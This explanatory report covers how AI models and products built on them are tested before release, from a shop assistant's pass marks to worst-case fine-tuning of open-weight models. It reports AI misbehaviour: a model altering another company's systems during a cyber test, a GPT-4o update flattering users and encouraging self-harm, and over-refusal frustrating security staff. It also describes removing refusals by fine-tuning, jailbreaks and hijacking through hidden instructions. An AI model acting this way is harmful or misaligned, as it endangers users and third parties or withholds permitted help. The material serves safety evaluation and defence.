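The August report runs to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) was grateful for it and thought Anthropic had revealed a lot of alarming information that it could have kept private. His praise assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic redacted one incident from the report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of these reports but, according to The Next Web, had not asked for one.

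### What a scientist would need to repeat a test

To repeat a test, a scientist needs the same version of the model, the same questions and instructions, the settings, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. Published AI results rarely come with all of these. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the reported measurements lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat them, such as the prompt wording, the limit on answer length, or the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

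Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same result, outsiders filled in 16.6% of these details and developers filled in none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

These figures cover leaderboards, papers and company blogs as well as system cards. There are also good reasons to keep some safety tests secret. Dyno has never published its RNA sequences, so Anthropic is confident that the model did not see them in training. If Dyno published them so that others could repeat the test, later models might learn the answers. Detailed questions about making weapons are also dangerous in themselves.

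Lack of access to the model can also be an obstacle. The ExploitBench benchmark measures how far a model can get in attacking 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. Anthropic ran it on Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, but a researcher who has only Fable 5.1 would end up measuring Opus 4.8.

Many reporting formats have been proposed, but developers have not widely adopted them. Reuel and colleagues therefore built a system that automatically collects published information about models, benchmarks and test runs, rather than giving developers another form to fill in. The system flags missing information and scores that are not comparable. It can also trace a headline score to what the test measured. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500.

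The system can use only published information, so developers would still have to publish the missing details. They could do this at little risk for most tests of everyday behaviour, since details such as the temperature setting do not help anyone build a weapon.

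## Reviewing a product built on the model

When a provider approves a model, its staff have not seen the furniture shop's instructions, order system or customers. They cannot know what the shop's assistant will do, so the shop needs its own review.

An assistant with access to order records can leak private data, and one with a refund tool can lose the shop money. Customers ask questions that no tester thought of, and some of them are angry or distressed. Errors also have consequences that they didn't have in the provider's tests, where an invented delivery date only lowers the model's score. A customer who is given that date in the shop's chat window may take a day off work to wait for a sofa.

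A product can also be safer than its model. If the lookup tool can open only the signed-in customer's orders, no prompt can make it reveal another customer's address. Test results for the model alone, good or bad, therefore don't show whether the product is safe.

### How Google separates the two reviews

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews models and applications separately. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Applications go through a common launch system, a central team of risk experts, and forums that deal only with applications.

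The agent in Google's Chrome browser shows what an application review has to consider. The agent uses the Gemini model to carry out tasks on websites, so Google added protections that would make little sense for the model alone:

- A second model vetoes actions that do not match what the user asked for.
- The agent can reach only data related to its task.
- A detector checks every page for hidden instructions.
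- The user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

Google's Personal Intelligence feature, which connects people's own data to Gemini, needed different protections. Users choose which data to connect, can chat without personalisation, and can have their activity deleted automatically.

Google also built a closed imitation of the web for testing agents, because an agent that misbehaves on the live internet could harm other people. Google describes its application reviews only in outline, so outsiders can't tell how often they stop a launch. Dividing the work still makes sense, because someone who is good at measuring a model's knowledge of viruses may not know what can go wrong on a checkout page.

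### Defining the use and reading the provider's documents

The shop has no forums or risk teams, but it can use two free, voluntary guides from NIST. The general guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision because the White House wants references to misinformation, diversity and climate change removed. That should make little difference to a shop's testing. The companion guide for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is more practical and lists actions an organisation can take.

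The shop should first write down what the assistant is for, who will use it and what it may do without asking a person. NIST recommends also listing foreseeable misuse and uses outside the intended purpose. For example, customers will ask a delivery assistant whether a bookcase is safe to attach to a plasterboard wall, even if the shop never meant it to answer such questions.

Next, staff list the worst plausible errors. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, so the list should include severe errors even if they are rare. The assistant's most common error will probably be giving a wrong delivery date, but revealing a customer's address to an abusive former partner would be much worse, though much rarer.

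The shop then reads the system card and the provider's technical guides against this list, mainly to find what the provider did not test. A card with hundreds of pages on weapons may not cover refund policies at all. The shop should also check whether the results apply to the version it will rent, in its customers' languages, and without the instructions used in the provider's own app. Those instructions can make a large difference, as they did in Anthropic's tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm.

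The shop should also find out which model will answer its customers. Anthropic's filters pass some Fable requests to an older model, so a shop that tests only ordinary questions may never test the model that answers its most sensitive ones. NIST advises organisations to reassess a rented model for any use that the original tests did not cover, which includes nearly all the uses most shops plan.

### Building tests from real cases

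NIST advises testing a system under conditions similar to those in which people will use it, and warns against judging it from narrow or anecdotal tests. For the shop, that means running the whole product, including the order lookup, on a copy of the shop's data, rather than launching after getting good answers to 20 questions.

Staff could draw several hundred delivery questions at random from last year's messages, with personal details removed. A random sample keeps the spelling mistakes, missing order numbers and customers who ask three things at once. It will contain few of the worst cases, so staff should write those separately. The two sets need separate scores, because the random one estimates how often the assistant fails and the written one is meant to expose particular faults. Staff should also withhold some cases from whoever writes the assistant's instructions. Otherwise that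 person may fix the answers to the test questions without improving the assistant's other answers.

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a procedure for grading the answers when an organisation cannot afford to have experts grade them all. Subject experts write the grading criteria, another AI model does most of the grading, and people check a share of the results. The grading model should come from a different family, because models tend to give higher scores to answers from their own. It should also reason at least as hard as the model it grades. If the grading model's scores stay close to the experts' on one criterion, the team can leave that criterion to the grading model and use the experts' time elsewhere.

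They tried the procedure on Redo.io, a non-profit service that Komarla founded. California's Racial Justice Act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence by showing racial disparities in similar cases, but public defenders rarely have statisticians. Redo.io calculates these statistics with ordinary software, then uses a language model to write a report explaining them. A lawyer must review every report before filing it.

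The trial also shows how easily a grading model can confuse a comparison. Komarla and Szymanski compared 11 settings of Claude and GPT models. They say they used one GPT grader throughout, but their results list Claude Opus as the grader for the GPT reports. Either GPT was grading its own family or the two families had different graders, so the best Claude score of 0.92 against GPT's 0.82 is weak evidence that Claude was better.

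### Setting the pass marks before seeing the scores

NIST recommends minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on deployment. The team should set them before testing, because people who have worked on a product for months tend to find reasons to accept whatever score it gets.

In the MERCI procedure, a product must reach a minimum score on every criterion as well as on average, because a high average can hide low scores on some of them. In Redo.io's second round, the grading model gave 30 reports an average of 0.92 out of 1, but only 0.74 for comparing the statistical methods and 0.75 for explaining the limits of the data. A lawyer who relied on a report that was weak in those areas could mislead a court.

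Komarla and Szymanski admit that the team had not set minimum scores in advance, and note that a minimum of 0.80 on each criterion would have failed the product twice. They decided to revise it instead of releasing it. Three human experts had also graded the reports, but their agreement was only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team blamed unclear criteria and did not rely on the experts' scores. But those scores included 0.96 for explaining the data's limits, so the grading model may have been too strict. Waiting still seems right, since the team did not yet have a measurement it could trust.

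The shop's marks might look like this:

| Error | Pass mark | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong delivery date | At most 2% of 500 answers | The chat window also shows the date from the order system |
| Promises a refund the shop does not owe | None in 300 tests | Staff approve every refund |
| Reveals another customer's address | None in any test | The lookup tool opens only the signed-in customer's orders |
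| Responds badly to a customer in distress | None in 100 written cases, with a person reading every reply | The chat window shows a helpline and alerts staff |

The numbers are only examples, and a hospital would need much stricter ones. Each mark should depend on the harm the error would do, and the worst errors should also have a limit that holds even if the model fails.

### How many clean tests are enough

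The assistant could pass all 300 refund tests and still have a rare fault. If its true failure rate were 1%, its chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At a higher failure rate, the chance would be even lower. Statisticians therefore call 1% the *95% upper limit* on its failure rate.

After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit *p* on the failure rate solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For more than a few dozen tests, *p* is close to 3/*n*. The table gives the highest number of failures a day consistent with each result.

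| Clean tests | 95% upper limit | At 1,000 requests a day | At 1 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 95 | 95,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1 every 100 days | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But the 300 clean tests that might satisfy a small shop would leave a large company unable to rule out 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean tests. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the shop would then need roughly 475 tests in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%.

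The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to ten. Redo.io's grading model produced 450 sets of scores, but it did so by grading 30 reports 15 times each. Even if all 30 reports had been perfect, the upper limit on the rate of faulty reports would have been about 10%.

Real use also changes over time. A test set from July will contain few questions about Christmas deliveries. The 1% limit does not apply to scammers, who deliberately look for requests that work and keep trying. The limit also depends on the grader noticing failures. If the grader misses half of them, 300 tests with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 2% rather than 1%.

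Few integrators can run 300,000 realistic tests, so for severe errors they need protection outside the model. If the assistant wrongly proposes a refund in at most 1% of requests, and the staff who check its proposals miss 1 mistake in 1,000, wrong refunds should occur at most once in 100,000 requests. This estimate holds only if the staff's misses are unrelated to the assistant's errors. However, staff who approve hundreds of good proposals may stop reading them carefully, and the assistant's mistakes can be convincing enough for staff to miss.

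### Running a trial and deciding

A trial is the best check on whether the tests resembled real use. The shop could first have the assistant draft replies for staff to correct, then let it answer a small share of customers directly. The trial has to last long enough for staff to discover errors. If deliveries take three weeks, staff can't tell after three days whether the assistant promised the right dates.

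Google followed a longer version of this sequence with its AI for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It worked with medical professionals to check the model's accuracy on past cases, then ran a large study with patients in India and Thailand. Local companies that built the model into their clinical systems had to obtain regulatory clearances themselves. Google also expands its AI products gradually, by language and region, which leaves time to find problems that English-language tests miss.

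One named person should then approve the launch, postpone it or reject it. NIST advises sending test results to whoever has the authority to release the system. In a small shop, the head of customer service may be a better choice than the developer, because that person will have to deal with the complaints.

A MERCI card records one round of testing. The team writes down the model, instructions, criteria, scores, decision and reasons, and names an accountable contact. It writes a card even when it decides against release, so that colleagues can reconsider the decision when a better model appears. Komarla and Szymanski accept that people without technical training will find the card hard to read. The approver will probably also need a plain-language page listing the remaining errors.

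### Planning for monitoring and withdrawal

Before launch, the shop should decide how it will notice a fault and what will make it switch the assistant off. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 chats a day and staff read 50 of them, chosen at random. If a fault affects 1% of chats, staff have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example within six days, but by then it will have affected about 60 customers. That may be acceptable if the assistant gives wrong delivery dates, but not if it leaks addresses, so every reply needs an automatic check for leaks.

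NIST recommends setting criteria for deactivation and telling people what alternative they can use. The shop might switch the assistant off after one leaked address, but merely return it to drafting replies if wrong dates exceed 4% in a week. Customers still need answers in either case, so NIST also advises testing the fallback. This may be manual work, which the shop will struggle to do if it has dismissed its customer service staff.

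The provider may also withdraw the model without warning, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A business that relied on it and had no second model or spare staff would have lost its assistant for more than two weeks.

### What to repeat when something changes

A new model can score better overall and still fail on cases the old one handled well. It may respond differently to an old instruction, or call the refund tool more often. The shop should use a fixed version if the provider offers one, so that an update does not reach customers before the shop has tested it.

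| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | All the tests, with the same pass marks, then a short trial |
| The provider changes a filter | Harmless questions it might block, attacks, and questions it passes to another model |
| The shop edits its instructions | All the automated tests, plus a person's check of the worst cases |
| The shop adds a tool | The list of worst errors, tests of the tool, and tests for hidden instructions |
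| The shop adds a new use or language | The whole review |

It helps to run the old and new models on the same cases and read every case that changed from a pass to a failure. If 10 answers improve and 10 get worse, the average stays the same, but one of the answers that got worse might involve an address.

The shop should also change one thing at a time. Redo.io's average score rose by 0.21 between its first two rounds, but the team had also revised the instructions and background material, so it could not tell how much each change contributed. Scores are comparable between rounds only on criteria that stayed the same. When test questions become outdated, the shop can add new ones while keeping some old ones for comparison.

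### How medical device rules deal with changes

American medical device makers can get some changes approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, covers AI-enabled software in devices. A maker submits a plan for the changes along with the device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the contents recommended in an earlier version of the guidance: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, although some changes still require one.

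The furniture shop could borrow this idea by deciding now which updates it will accept and what tests they must pass. But such a plan works best for changes the maker controls, and a maker that rents a language model may not know what the provider will change or when.

That problem has not yet arisen, because no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices in August. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions for comment. The FDA suggests basing its requirements on a device's clinical importance and how independently it acts. According to the law firm Katten, makers would test a device much as medical schools test doctors, first with benchmarks and then with clinical confirmation. After launch, they might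 also have to monitor both the underlying model and their own version of it.

The paper also proposes letting the model's developer give the FDA confidential information that the device maker never sees. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a supplier of gel capsules that tells the regulator, but not the drug company, how it makes them. Submitting this information would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. This division is sensible, but it would make the maker responsible for a component it cannot fully inspect, so its own tests would have to find problems without that information.

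Banks get less help from regulators. In April 2026 three US regulators revised their unenforceable guidance on managing the risks of models, including models bought from vendors. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says generative AI is outside its scope because the technology is new and changing quickly. An opinion piece in American Banker argued that this exclusion does not excuse banks from governing such tools, which seems right, since a chatbot that misquotes a mortgage rate harms the customer whether or not the guidance covers it.

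### Dividing the work by contract

The provider is usually best placed to look after the model, its filters and the service that runs it. The shop controls its own instructions, data and tools, and what it tells customers. Disputes are most likely when a fault involves parts that each controls, for example when an updated model starts offering refunds because it interprets the shop's old instructions more broadly.

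NIST recommends contracts that clearly assign responsibility for incidents and for changes to the system over time. It also suggests asking for notice of serious incidents, agreed response times, and the right to evaluate the supplier's processes. The shop would also benefit from terms that give it advance notice of a new model and a period in which it can keep using the old one. Without them, it may be unable to retest as planned. The contract should also limit what the provider may do with customers' messages.

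A small shop will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms, but it can still compare providers by how long they keep old versions available. It can also avoid giving the assistant powers that would be dangerous if the provider made a mistake. A contract can settle which company pays, but it generally does not remove a customer's claim against the shop or either company's duties under AI laws.

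The two companies also need to agree on how to report faults to each other. The provider can see the conversation in which the assistant promised to deliver a sofa on Tuesday, but only the shop will find out that it did not arrive. The provider has little chance of correcting the error unless the shop reports it.

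## Reviewing open weights before they are published

The furniture shop could also download an open model and run its assistant on its own machines. No provider would then filter its customers' messages, look for misuse or fix the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. The shop may well add them, but a scammer who downloads the same model won't. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to find out what the model could do if a determined user modified it.

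### What changes after a download

Besides dropping the filters, users can remove a model's trained refusals by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further, usually on a small amount of new data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

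Users can also weaken a model by accident. A shop, for example, might fine-tune one on old delivery questions and make it worse at responding to a customer in distress. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that well-meant fine-tuning can damage safety training and that standard tests often miss the change.

A developer can't recall open weights after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues found people were downloading more than three million times a month.

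A reviewer can learn rather little about an open model from its refusal rates. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised developers of earlier open models for estimating harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, because a serious attacker would alter that version first. The team ran a *worst-case fine-tuning test* before OpenAI, where they work, published its model's weights. In such a test, developers train a private copy of the model to stop refusing and to become as good as possible at dangerous tasks, then measure what it can do.

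The test has to measure whether a model can give correct answers to dangerous requests, as well as whether it will answer them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. That is alarming, but an answer alone doesn't show that the model can give correct instructions.

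### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Many people can therefore run them without renting a large cluster that someone else might monitor.

OpenAI had to determine whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High threshold for biology or cyberattacks in the company's framework, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

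Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. First they trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they made a biology version, trained to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, and a hacking version, trained on 264 security puzzles.

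They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with those of the leading open models of the time.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, though often by little |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
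| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | No comparison |

The model's biology scores rose partly because it had stopped refusing to answer and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

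The model's hacking ability hardly improved. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals didn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

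OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that on most tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned model's scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available.

This was a much harder test than counting refusals, and a company without OpenAI's training methods would struggle to match it. But it probably did not find the worst case. The team had fairly little training data, gave the model simple tools, and did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also measured only what the best methods of mid-2025 could do, and anyone who kept a copy of the model can apply every method invented since.

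The comparison with o3 also offers limited reassurance. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but o3 already beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so a slightly weaker model may still have been close to the threshold. OpenAI could monitor customers who used o3 through its interface and close their accounts. It can't do that with people who run an open model on their own computers, so an open model with the same score is more useful to a criminal.

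### What METR reviewed and what it left out

METR reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI gave it an early draft, a description of the training data, and results from a trial on another model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

Some of the advice clearly improved the testing. OpenAI corrected a biology test that had been overstating performance and reran all the models on it. It also added training material closer to that test, which mattered because the test was the only one of the four on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI counts nine recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

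The more serious disagreement was about thresholds. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them, its reasons for choosing them, or how it had registered them. Readers can therefore check the scores but not how OpenAI got from them to its verdict. Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result, but only OpenAI knows whether it kept to the ones it set.

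The review had other limits. OpenAI accepted only advice that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also wrote under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but METR kept its conclusions.

OpenAI's assumptions about attackers omitted a case that deserves more attention than METR's footnote gives it. A biology start-up with a large budget could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. A criminal could then download a much more capable biology model without paying for the training. Nobody would need to intend harm before that last step. Developers can't test every future descendant of their model, but they could at least estimate how much capability a well-funded specialist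 company might add.

### Small steps and the marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, since withholding a model prevents few crimes if criminals can already download an equally capable one. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison with available models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights.

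OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This error made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's case. A larger problem arises when every developer makes the same argument.

Suppose developers agree that a release is acceptable if it scores no more than 10 points above the best existing open model. If the best score starts at 20 and each release raises it by 10, it reaches 70 after five releases. Every release followed the rule, but the public now has a model that no developer could have published at the start. Wallace and colleagues warned about this possibility and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

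Open models' cyber abilities rose quickly enough in 2026 to make this a practical concern. The Chinese developer Z.ai gives these scores on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, in its model card *GLM-5.3* (2026):

| Open model | Launched in 2026 | Score | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24.4 | |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4 | 22.2 |

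The best open score more than doubled over the summer, even though Moonshot AI, another Chinese company and the developer of Kimi K3, could have described its own contribution as modest. The choice of comparison also matters. GLM-5.3 was a large advance on Kimi K3, but the best closed model on the card scored 78.0. A developer that compared GLM-5.3 with closed models could therefore claim that it added nothing new, but that would ignore the filters and account checks around the closed models.

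A review can avoid much of this problem by using two baselines. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 that OpenAI uses for its biology threshold, helps the developer judge whether the model is dangerous. The developer can then compare the model with the tools available now to help judge whether withholding it would do any good. If the model is dangerous by the fixed baseline but adds little to current tools, the developer should say that those tools already pose a similar danger to the public.

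If someone else would publish an equal model three months later, a release still adds roughly three months of misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. It puts the gap at 4 to 7 months for recent open models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A developer that narrows the gap gives defenders less time, even if the same ability would have arrived eventually. The developer also can't be certain that a rival would have released an equal model, and its own release gives that rival an excuse to do so.

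### Filtering the training data

A model is less likely to help with something it never learned, and an attacker who wants to teach it has to collect the missing material. Casper and colleagues regard filtering training data as a promising safeguard for open weights, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. They cite experiments in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

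OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but the result was disappointing. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made those cuts. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset may leave enough for a capable model to learn from.

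Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to produce fairly durable protection, while filtering a niche topic or an attitude such as toxicity does not. Developers often publish too little about what they removed for close comparison of their methods. Cyberattacks are a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking data used to train the model before publishing its weights. This is a reasonable precaution, but GLM-5.3 suggests that further training could undo it. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. Z.ai writes in the model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during that stage, and the model's scores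 on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled. Somebody with Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and enough money could try the same. To find out how much protection the data cuts provide, Moonshot would have to fine-tune a copy for hacking and compare it with a copy of a model trained without the cuts.

### Making a model harder to alter

Developers can also use *tamper-resistant training*, which is meant to make later attempts to add harmful abilities work poorly. A related method, *unlearning*, is intended to remove knowledge the model has already acquired.

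Neither makes tampering impossible. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work too burdensome for most attackers. A claim that a model "resists tampering" is therefore of little use unless the developer states how much data, computing power and skill its testers used. A defence that raises the cost of removing refusals from $100 to $10,000 may stop a casual attacker, but not one with a million dollars, like the attacker in OpenAI's test.

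Raising the cost of altering a model still helps, because far more people can afford $100 than a million dollars. But it helps less over time, because once one capable person has altered the model and posted the new weights, everyone else can download them for free. The developer therefore has to consider how cheaply others could get an altered copy, as well as the cost of making the first one.

Wallace and colleagues justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that the model was not dangerous enough to need tamper resistance. But they expected that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High threshold, and developers would then need new ways to stop users from training them for certain tasks. On current evidence, a developer whose model is already above a dangerous threshold shouldn't count on tamper resistance to make publication safe.

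### Serving the model before publishing the weights

A developer can offer a model through its own interface for a while before publishing the weights. During that time, it can watch how people use the model and reconsider publishing the weights. Several Chinese developers now do something like this, but the periods are short.

| Model | Hosted launch or announcement | Planned wait before the weights |
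|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Up to 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Two weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Up to 12 days |

Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) quoted Moonshot's promise to release that model's weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that it had done so.

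The delay before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights at least left time for outside testing. The British and American institutes published a joint evaluation on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but that one success led the institutes to conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone gave it initial access.

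The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. Moonshot then published the weights, TechInformed reported. This may be defensible because the model performed well below the best closed models. But the safeguards had failed while Moonshot could still control access, and after publication users could remove them.

Two weeks is a short time to review open weights. OpenAI allowed 14 business days, nearly three weeks, just to carry out its reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss. Meta's experience is another reason to wait longer. It gave developers access to its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and disclosed on 5 August that the model had altered another company's systems during a cyber test. A developer that published weights after 12 days would have done so before that disclosure. According to MacCarthy, Meta planned to publish the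 weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

Promising a release date also makes the release harder to postpone, because customers plan around the date and competitors notice a delay. It would be better to announce the tests the model must pass and publish the weights once it passes them.

### What developers and governments disclosed in 2026

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when Z.ai released it on 16 June. The American institute CAISI noted in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai had reported no results for cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Z.ai had not published a safety framework for the model either, although three people at the company contributed to the risk management framework for open weights by Tse and colleagues.

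CAISI filled part of the gap with its own tests. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models.

The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. CAISI's first result was less harsh, probably because its testers presented the requests differently. A model that refuses only when the user says they are a criminal offers little protection. Opus 4.7's refusals, however, would also have frustrated honest security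 staff.

CAISI found that, in simulated office work, none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. The model also took longer to hijack than other open models when CAISI used automatically developed attacks, though not as long as closed American models. This resistance benefits a business like the furniture shop if it keeps the safeguards, but resistance to misuse matters less once the user controls the weights.

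These government tests produced useful results for unaltered models, but they did not measure the worst case, which OpenAI's fine-tuning test was designed to estimate. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI thought it had probably underestimated open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

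Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 gave detailed cyber scores, including the model's performance against Chrome, but no safeguard results. It presented the model's increased hacking ability as a feature, even though Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights because of that ability. The card did not include how often the model refused requests, what Z.ai had strengthened during the delay, or what fine-tuning could add.

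*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with such cybersecurity skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". It suggests that the warning may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. Some suspicion of the warning is fair, since OpenAI sells competing closed models. But Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher on the same benchmark.

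Kimi K3.1 Pro made thorough documentation even more important. Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it an overall score of 55 at launch, just above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 53. A general score does not measure dangerous abilities. But Anthropic wrote more than 200 pages about its model and OpenAI delayed its model, so open developers are now publishing models that score in the range where closed developers do their most extensive reviews.

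### What a safety document for open weights needs

Most open models are much weaker than these, and their documentation is often sparse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific information, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy.

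The 75.2% figure makes the developers' safety documentation look better than it was. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contained only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the failures. More popular models were not better documented. Developers also rarely disclosed in the cards whether they had trained their model on another model's answers, so an integrator could not tell where the model's refusal behavior came from.

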